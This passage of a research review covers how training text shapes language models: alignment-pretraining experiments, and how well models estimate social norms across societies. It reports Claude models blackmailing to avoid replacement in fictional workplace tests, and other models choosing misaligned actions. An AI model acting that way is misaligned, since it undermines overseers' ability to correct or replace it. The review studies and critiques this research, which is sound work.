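In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, varying what the training text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. About 500 billion of these were general web text, and 50 billion were used in midtraining, a shorter stage with higher-quality text.

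The researchers trained the first model on the original text. For the second, they removed documents about AI. For the other two, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the tokens. One set showed AI systems misbehaving and the other showed them behaving well, often after considering misconduct and deciding against it. The synthetic documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries.

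The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions about situations in which an AI could misbehave. Each question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last two columns, the researchers had also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

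| Training text | Matching documents, before post-training | No matching documents, before post-training | Matching documents, after post-training | No matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, with added bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, with added good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

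Before post-training, good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and their effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. Bad examples had a small effect on the matching questions and none on the others. Combining filtering with good examples lowered the rate on matching questions only from 9% to 4%, and the difference nearly disappeared after post-training.

The filtering result is weaker evidence about negative portrayals than it seems. The filter removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged about 9% of the web text, including neutral technical writing and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The filtered model was therefore trained on less text of every kind about AI, so its lower rate of misaligned choices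 can't show that stories of bad AI systems caused the unfiltered model's higher rate.

The unfiltered model's 45% score may reflect poor understanding of the questions more than a leaning towards misconduct. The researchers asked every question with the two options in both orders, so a model that chose at random, or always chose the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model was the most inclined of all the models to choose by position, and good examples may have helped partly by making the questions easier to understand. But training text can push a model well past 50%. When the researchers added bad examples only in about the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time.

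### What post-training changed

The model with added good examples still did better after post-training, which consisted of about two million sample conversations followed by about 260,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, its rate on the matching questions was 13%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Adding good examples only in the final 1% of training worked almost as well (15%), although it used less than a tenth as much synthetic text.

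Contrary to the hypothesis, the model with added bad examples chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the unfiltered and filtered models did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct makes such conduct easier for post-training to target. The rate was lower only when the bad examples appeared throughout pretraining. When the same examples came at the end, the rate after post-training was 43%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

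OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two more capable models of about the same size, were trained without special documents about AI, yet they chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time under the same instruction. Good examples are evidently one way to get a low rate, but developers can reach a similar rate without them.

The format of the documents also seemed to matter. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but the stories had much less effect than the synthetic documents. They point out that the synthetic documents resembled the test questions, while the stories contained a lot of plot and scenery and seldom involved high stakes.

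### Training Claude on better-behaved characters

Fiction worked better for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some of its 2025 models misbehaved in tests that put an AI in a fictional workplace where misconduct, such as blackmail, would help it reach a goal or avoid replacement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct. They concluded that the main problem was that post-training had mostly covered conversations, so a model that had to act on its own fell back on expectations from pretraining. In their account, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

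In a test that varied the name of the AI in the scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

Next, they trained a model on about 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic intends Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. After a short round of ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that had only the chat training.

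Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and the narration explained what the character was thinking. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features matter, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

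Their other experiments suggest that examples teach a model much more when they include an explanation. When they trained a model on about 10,000 cases in which an AI declined to misbehave, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Examples of compliance that omit the reason may therefore teach a model little, even when they closely resemble the situation the model will face.

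The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making a smaller Claude model harmless. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, adds that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail on this test, whereas one earlier model did so up to 96% of the time. This change can't be attributed to stories alone, since Anthropic also changed its post-training in several other ways, including by training two of the models on situations that resembled the test.

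### Was science fiction to blame?

The experiments show that documents and stories about well-behaved AI systems can reduce misconduct, and that the AI's name makes a difference. They don't show where the misconduct came from, because adding these texts could reduce it even if a lack of them didn't cause it.

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. To test this, they would have had to train two models from scratch, one with science fiction and one without, and they did not report doing so. The effect of the name fits their account but also has a simpler explanation. Post-training had taught good conduct to a character called Claude, and some of it may not have carried over to a character with another name, whatever the model had learned from fiction.

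Press reports were less cautious. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presents the source of the behaviour as established. Anthropic's public statements were also firmer than its technical post. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company attributing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

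Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest to the missing experiment, but their filter removed factual writing about AI as well as the fiction. A fairer test would remove only the stories in which AI systems behave badly and replace them with similar stories about something else.

### How well the effect holds up

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tried to reproduce the findings of Tice and colleagues on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, compares three versions of the model: one trained on about 340 million tokens of the good examples, one on the same amount of the bad examples, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, programming and other subjects, without any safety training.

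On the original questions, the three versions ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the version with good examples and the version with bad examples mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. The version with bad examples did better than the one with good examples on one of these tests, which measured concern for people's well-being. When the model had to carry out tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

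This weakens the case for fixing a corpus by changing its ratio of good conduct to bad. If both kinds of example help equally, the benefit may come from drawing the model's attention to the subject. OpenAI suggested this explanation but did not test it.

Later training can also undo the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns voyages to crews. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that shares out the work fairly without regard to price. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest one later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed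 the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

A model can therefore state a norm correctly without following it. Baines and colleagues also found that rules had only a weak effect on the models' behavior when the documents mentioned them but the later examples did not demonstrate them. Training on the documents raised compliance with such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

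Other results are more favourable. Researchers at Anthropic found that training models on documents explaining the intended behaviour before showing them examples of it worked better than the examples alone, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000. *Teaching Claude Why* also reports lasting effects, so the disagreement between studies may come from differences in the documents or in the later training. Most of these studies tested one or two kinds of document on a few models, which is too little evidence to tell what explains the disagreement.

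*Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model could notice that nothing else in the corpus refers to the invented documents, conclude that they are fabricated, and come to distrust the people who trained it. None of these experiments found this, but they were not designed to look for it.

### From AI systems to people

There seems to be no published experiment that rebalances accounts of ordinary human conduct so that violations and compliance appear as often as they do in life. Some researchers have proposed broader changes to training data. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) recommends designing the data to reflect good values from the first token, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) includes upsampling and filtering in a plan for AI that helps people flourish. Neither settles what mix of human conduct a model should learn from.

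The closest experiment changed how documents described people who use AI. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had a language model write four matching sets of documents about 1,625 realistic situations, such as a researcher asking an AI assistant to survey a field. The documents in one set said that most users want to help others, and those in another said that most want to exploit others. The other two sets described users who were pursuing legitimate goals of their own or just finishing a task. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set.

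The copies' answers about people changed accordingly. The one trained on documents about exploitation, which the researchers call the antisocial model, interpreted 78% of harmless requests as ill-intentioned, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. Its answers also showed less trust in people generally, including people the documents had never described. Even when these documents made up 1% of the training text, the model chose the antisocial description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

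The antisocial model's own behavior changed too. In a simulated fishery, five AI agents shared a lake and had to avoid overfishing it for 12 months. Groups of five unmodified models always succeeded. When the researchers replaced one member with the antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted the 12 months. When the replacement was a model trained on documents about helpful users, 14 of 15 did. A corpus that over-reports bad conduct might therefore affect both how a model predicts people will act and how it acts itself, though these documents were far more one-sided than ordinary text.

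Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI systems. That copy rarely endorsed the claim that users are exploitative, and it behaved differently from the antisocial model. Text about AI and text about people evidently have different effects, so a method developed for text about AI may not work for text about people.

Filtering would be especially hard to apply to human norms. A word search can find most documents about robots, but a large part of any corpus is about people. Removing accounts of violations would also remove the complaints and apologies that reveal the rules. For AI, Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that their filtered model did worse than the one with good examples because its training text contained hardly any high-stakes choices. This is a reason to keep accounts of violations and add accounts of ordinary conduct.

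### Too many good examples

Tice and colleagues added examples of good AI behaviour to get good behaviour, which makes sense when the aim is to shape how an assistant acts. None of the experiments with AI characters tried to match the share of bad examples to how often real AI systems misbehave. A model that has to tell people what others usually do needs accurate training text, because text that is too flattering can distort its answers as badly as text that is too grim.

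The developer in the dinner example could keep the 40 mentions of no-shows and add stories about reliable guests. Once the text contains 1,960 mentions of reliable guests, its no-show rate matches the true rate of 2%. With 39,960, the rate in the text falls to 0.1%, one-twentieth of the true rate. Where writers already leave out petty violations, even the first added story about law-abiding people would make the text less accurate.

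Kumar and colleagues found signs of this opposite bias. In one game, the model had $10 and could send some of it to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could return part of it or keep everything. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had exploited people, the antisocial model sent almost nothing, but the model trained on documents about helpful users still sent $4.30 on average. This is puzzling because both models sent nothing after seeing only three such exchanges. Even so, the result shows that a model with an overly positive view of people can keep trusting someone despite good reason not to.

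Invented examples can introduce other distortions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used about 3,000 documents to teach a small model compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, though the documents supplied about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The documents consistently depicted concern for animal welfare as leading to efficiency and innovation. A model could learn from them that kindness always brings benefits, much as *Moral Stories* could teach it that misconduct nearly always ends badly.

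Training a language model on thousands of stories in which guests turn up and diners pay might also lead it to treat these acts as unusual, just as Susan's remark about paying the cashier made paying seem unusual to some readers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A developer could instead add documents that state how common something is. Kumar and colleagues' documents did this loosely by presenting one motive as predominant, and the models' estimates of how many users had each motive shifted to match. A report that about 2% of guests fail to turn up might correct a model's expectations without thousands of stories about dinner. But the models' estimates still differed from each other even after the researchers told them that their training had contained false information. A wrong figure would probably affect a model's estimates as much as a right one, so the developer would need a count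 or a survey before writing the documents.

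## Testing the inferred norms against people

Researchers can find a wrong figure in the training documents only by comparing the model's answers with information that doesn't come from text. Other corrections need the same check, whether researchers assume a value for k, fit a mention model or pay people for ordinary stories.

### How to run a test

A researcher who takes the list of behaviours from news stories or forum posts will test only the conduct that people write about. A model could do well on such a list and still do poorly on other behaviours. The list therefore also needs dull behaviours, such as returning a library book or reading in a waiting room. The researcher can generate these by combining a list of ordinary behaviours with a list of places and keeping every combination, however boring.

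For each behaviour, the researcher asks how common it is and, separately, how much people approve of it. Some items should have very different answers. For example, many drivers go slightly over the speed limit although the rule forbids it, and hardly anyone gives a kidney to a stranger although most people would admire it. Without such items, a model that treats "common" and "approved" as the same thing could pass the test.

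Asking the two questions in separate conversations is safer, because beliefs about what is common can affect judgments of what is acceptable. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment by Jaeger in which people rated how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution. Their ratings were about 5 points higher on a 21-point scale when they learned that 90% of people take the precaution than when they learned that 10% do. Changing the cost of the precaution shifted ratings by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Language models also gave more weight to what most people do than to cost. A model that overestimates how many people skip a precaution might therefore be too lenient about skipping it, even if everything it read about approval was accurate.

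The benchmark must not come from text. Researchers can measure approval by surveying people. Frequency is best measured by counts, which exist for some very ordinary behavior. Restaurants know how many bookings are no-shows, libraries know how many books come back late, and transport companies check samples of tickets. Where no count exists, researchers can ask people what they did themselves.

The last step is to check the direction of the errors as well as their size. Suppose a model estimates how often people break four norms, and the researcher has reliable figures for each. The numbers in this table are invented.

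| Violation | True rate | Model's estimate | Odds in the estimate ÷ true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a restaurant without paying | 0.5% | 2% | 4.1 |
| Not turning up to a dinner | 2% | 8% | 4.3 |
| Jumping a queue | 5% | 17% | 3.9 |
| Not thanking the host | 10% | 30% | 3.9 |

The last column shows that the model overestimates the odds of every violation about fourfold. The average error, about ten percentage points, gives little indication of this, and a rank correlation would be perfect because the model puts the four violations in the right order. The ratio is like the over-reporting factor k, but for the model's answers instead of the text. If the text over-reports violations by a factor of 200, a model with a factor of 4 has removed most of the bias. If some ratios were well above 1 and others well below, the more likely problem would be that the model has learned little about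 these norms.

### Facts with clear answers

Researchers first ran tests like this on facts simpler than norms. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, revisited Gordon and Van Durme's examples with three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things over a lifetime. Then they looked at which verbs the models assigned high probability in sentences such as "The person is ___".

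On a measure where 0 means the estimated frequencies match the real ones, simple phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77. The models did better than the counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse on breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated the frequency of very rare events, sometimes more than the text did. BERT's most likely completions of "The person is ___" were "killed" (7.5%) and "married" (6.6%). Shwartz and Choi suspect that BERT overestimated how often people die because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa was trained on text from the web and overestimated newsworthy events such as murders and arrests.

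One would expect models that predict text to copy its bias but not exaggerate it. Still, this test differs from asking a modern model how often people die, because a model answering that question can reason about the world as well as continue a sentence.

Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models know the colours of things, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, where unusual cases such as a blue cat can appear. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The World of an Octopus* that this benchmark had the same bias as the models. They instead paid people to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", though people agree that bananas are typically yellow.

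*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) used the same ratings to test much larger models. The table shows how often each method named the right colour for the 198 objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots. Some models also saw five worked examples before the question.

| Method | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts from Google's books | 43.9% | not applicable |
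| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.4% | not tested |
| RoBERTa (0.3 billion) | 42.9% | not tested |
| PaLM, smallest version (8 billion) | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest version (540 billion) | 53.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3, largest version (about 175 billion) | 71.2% | 82.3% |

The small models were no better than counting phrases, and the largest were nearly twice as accurate. Across all 521 objects, accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 36.3% for the phrase counts to 64.9% for the largest PaLM with examples. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the phrase counts, so the large models were not simply memorizing which colour words appear next to which objects. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may learn colours from longer passages, or learn that a word like "most" introduces what is typical.

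This is more encouraging than Kamath and colleagues' finding that scale did little to improve models trained on captions. But colours are an easy case, because a large library will have a children's book or gardening manual stating that bananas are yellow, while few books give the share of dinner guests who fail to turn up.

The worked examples raised the largest PaLM's score by 28 points. The model evidently had information that the question alone did not elicit, so a badly worded question can make a model look more biased than it is.

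Kauf and colleagues' tests of events come closer to social conduct. The five models they tested gave a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both events were possible but one was less likely, the models favored the likelier event in 74% to 84% of pairs, while people's average ratings favored it in 95%. This second task was harder partly because the answers were less clear. People's ratings of the two events differed by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 in the first task. Larger models narrowed the gap with people but did not close it. Breaking a norm is nearly always possible, so questions about how often people do it are more like the second task.

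### Approval in the United States

Models do very well at estimating what Americans approve of. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations, so the 555 scenarios include many that people would have little reason to write about. Examples are crying on a bus, drinking water at a job interview and doing a jigsaw puzzle in church. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

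The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios and missed the average by 0.68 points. All 555 participants were further from the average. Three models from later in 2025 were more accurate than at least 98% of the participants. Each scenario had only about 40 ratings, so the averages were typically uncertain by about 0.3 points, and part of the models' error is noise in those averages.

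The comparison with individual people favors the models, because the models estimated an average rating, while each participant gave a personal rating in whole numbers. A participant who knew exactly what other Americans think, but disagreed with them, would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe the shared standard is.

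*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* removes this difference by having 320 people estimate the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Averaging many people's estimates gave a much more accurate result, because different people make different mistakes. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best. The same answer about a norm from four models is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent opinions that agree.

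The direction of the errors varies by scenario. The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest off, so these errors are much larger than usual. A minus sign means the model overestimated how strict people would be.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
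| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that three of the models took reading in church to mean reading a private book, while people thought of hymns and scripture. Something similar may have happened with reading in class. Pupils read in class all the time, but a writer has little reason to mention it unless a pupil is reading the wrong thing. If so, the models, much like the readers who heard that John had paid the cashier, inferred that something was odd about the act because someone mentioned it. GPT-5 avoided this mistake.

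In the kissing example, the model was too lenient. The researchers suspect that novels and films often show romance in cinemas but seldom show people nearby being annoyed by it. Reporting bias can therefore make a model too lenient as well as too strict. Of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, six were too lenient and four too strict.

### Differences between societies

The results are much less favourable when the test extends beyond the United States. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Participants rated 150 scenarios, made by combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers prompted four models to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

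| Model | Spread between societies (1 = same as the survey) | Correlation with the survey across societies | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

All four models understated the measured differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given act. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on both counts than GPT-5, which is seven months older. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores may be out of date.

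The low correlations are the more serious problem. A forecaster with little information does best by keeping estimates close to the overall average. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.25 with the truth, the ideal spread is about a quarter of the real one. By that standard, the models' estimates exaggerated the differences, and stretching them further to match the survey's spread would make them less accurate.

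Eriksson and colleagues checked several other explanations. Within each society, the models' numbers varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the models were not compressing their numbers in general. Asking in the local language restored some of the missing variation between societies, but the added differences improved the match with the survey for only two of the four models. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

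The survey's participants were mostly students, with an average age under 30, and were not a representative sample of any society. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples. In the societies with enough students to compare, telling GPT-5 to estimate the views of university students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Why kissing was easier than talking

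The models were much better at telling societies apart on some behaviours, such as kissing and flirting, than on others, such as talking and reading a newspaper. Some survey participants had also said what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would call the main problem with it. The more often they answered that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the better the models did, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours.

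Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar conduct more openly in text. This fits what we know about reporting bias. A couple kissing in a public park may offend people in one country and not in another, so travel writers have a reason to warn about it, but little reason to mention that people may talk there. But the researchers did not count how often either subject comes up in text, and 15 behaviours is a small number.

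The survey suggests another explanation. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which reports the results, found that whether people call something vulgar depends mostly on the act itself. The situation and other factors account for only 9% of the variation, compared with 60% for "inconsiderate" and 79% for "lacks sense". Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity tend to be less religious and are more permissive overall, particularly about vulgar acts. A model could therefore guess how people in a country feel about kissing from a general idea of how religious the country is, without having read anything about kissing there, but it would have no such shortcut for guessing where people mind someone reading a newspaper in a restaurant.

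Post-training might also contribute. Developers often train models to be careful with sexual content and with generalizations about nationalities. Caution about nationalities could make a model understate differences between societies, and caution about sex could make it too strict. But neither would obviously help a model work out which societies mind kissing more. The four models, from three companies, largely agreed on which behaviours were easy and which were hard. This suggests a common cause, such as similar pretraining text or the way the norms vary, although the companies' post-training methods may be similar too.

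Text coverage and the religious shortcut both explain the pattern reasonably well, but they make different predictions. If text coverage explains it, models should do well on dull behaviours in the few countries where writers discuss them. For example, travel guides often mention that people in Japan avoid phone calls on public transport. If models rely on the shortcut, they should do badly on dull behaviours everywhere.

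The models were stricter than people, rating the scenarios on average between 0.19 and 0.64 points lower on a scale that spans five points. Training text full of complaints could have this effect. Text from stricter times could too, but probably not by much, because the average change in ratings for 12 of the behaviours over about twenty years was only about 0.06 points. The young participants may also have been more permissive than their societies as a whole. All the models had been through post-training, so their scores do not show whether they were already strict after pretraining.

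### Reactions to violations

Models also seem to expect more punishment than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) created a dataset called NormReact from 450 norm violations taken from Social Chemistry 101. They asked 871 Americans how an observer would react to each one, and separately how the observer should react. The observer could be a close friend or relative, a more distant acquaintance or a stranger.

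People expected restraint, especially from those with no tie to the offender. They thought that close friends and relatives would do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. They expected close friends and relatives to confront the offender in 35% of cases, but strangers in only 8%. People also thought that observers would gossip but did not think they should.

All six models predicted too much punishment. The three smaller models, which anyone can download, erred most, overestimating gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When the question changed to what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint. But the three larger commercial models and one of the smaller ones shifted towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

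GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wrongness of the acts about as people did, so their mistakes about what people do in response did not come simply from judging the acts too harshly.

Reporting bias is a plausible explanation. An observer who sees something wrong and walks on has no story to tell, so text should contain far more accounts of confrontation than of silence. Rai and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that post-training may reward decisive answers and that safety rules may push models to condemn bad conduct openly. They tested only post-trained models and leave the question open.

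The benchmark records what people expect, which may differ from what happens. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how much others punish. If that is true here, the models would be even further from reality than they appear. The littering experiment in Cologne does not support this, since about 15% of the passengers reprimanded a stranger. But one offence at two German railway stations is hardly comparable with 450 different misdeeds, and settling the question would take many more such experiments.

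### Forecasts and the effect of post-training

A model's beliefs about whether people keep their commitments should affect its forecasts. For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 scenarios about uncertain outcomes. In one, a person has begun exercising at home three times a week, and the first two weeks have gone well. The researchers asked models, in separate questions, for the probability that the person will still be exercising regularly at some later point and the probability that the person won't. Only a few of the scenarios concern commitments like this, while others are about exams, shops or government policy.

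The two probabilities should add up to 100%. The benchmark's score is

score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and a positive score is supposed to indicate optimism. Fourteen of the 16 models had positive scores, from 4.2 to 16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were the exceptions.

But the formula is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 80% and failure 30% or the reverse. A model that always gives success 95% and failure 5% scores zero, even if those estimates are far too optimistic. The score measures whether a model overstates the chance of whatever the question mentions, good or bad. The average probabilities for six of the models show this.

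| Model | Average for the good outcome | Average for the bad outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five models classified as optimistic gave the bad outcome a higher probability than the good one. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities, but they still classify it as optimistic. The scenarios are also invented, so they have no right answer to compare with. The benchmark therefore can't show that models expect too much or too little of people.

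A practical lesson is to ask about both outcomes. Suppose a model estimates that 92% of guests turn up and, in another conversation, that 14% don't. These answers imply no-show rates of 8% and 14%. Their average, 11%, is a better measure of the model's underlying estimate than either answer alone. When a scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it, so someone who already has a reliable count can include it in the question.

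The most useful part of the study compares 11 pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Some pretrained models often failed to answer in the required format. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the one pretrained Mistral model did so 11% of the time. Even so, shifts this large and consistent within a family are unlikely to be accidental.

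Post-training can therefore shift a model's numerical estimates by more than many of the biases researchers hope to measure, and it can shift different models in opposite directions. If a finished model overestimates how often people break a rule, the error may come from its training text, its post-training or both. To attribute the error to the training text, a researcher also has to test the pretrained version, preferably with worked examples to help it answer in the right format.

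### Approval is not frequency

A model's success at estimating approval does not show that it can estimate frequency. Strimling et al. and Eriksson et al. asked models to estimate how appropriate people find an act, not how often people do it. A model could correctly estimate that nearly everyone disapproves of guests who fail to turn up, and still estimate that a third of guests do it. Approval is probably easier to learn than frequency, because reporting bias distorts it less.

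The wording of a test can blur the distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms. In one prompt, Galarnyk and colleagues told models that a rule of thumb is "a descriptive cultural norm" and then asked what portion of people agree with it. This question is about an injunctive norm, and a model could answer it correctly without knowing whether anyone follows the rule.

The 90-society survey could provide a first test of a model's judgments of frequency. Besides rating how appropriate the scenarios were, some participants rated how common they were, from "extremely uncommon" to "extremely common". Researchers could ask a model the same question and compare the answers. Each scenario has about 377 such ratings, which is enough for a worldwide average but only about four per society. The ratings also record people's impressions, which can be wrong in the same direction as the model's.

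Counts would make a stronger benchmark, and with enough of them a researcher could also test whether reporting bias causes the errors. The researcher would ask the model about many kinds of violation, some with heavy coverage per case and some with almost none, and work out the ratio of odds for each. If the model learned its estimates from what people choose to write about, the ratio should be highest for offences like murder and much lower for late library books. A model that overestimates late library books just as badly probably has a different problem, such as giving high numbers for anything the question mentions. Unpaid wages would be a particularly good test because newspapers rarely report them. A model affected by reporting bias should underestimate them relative to shoplifting, while a model with a general bias toward predicting bad behaviour should overestimate both.
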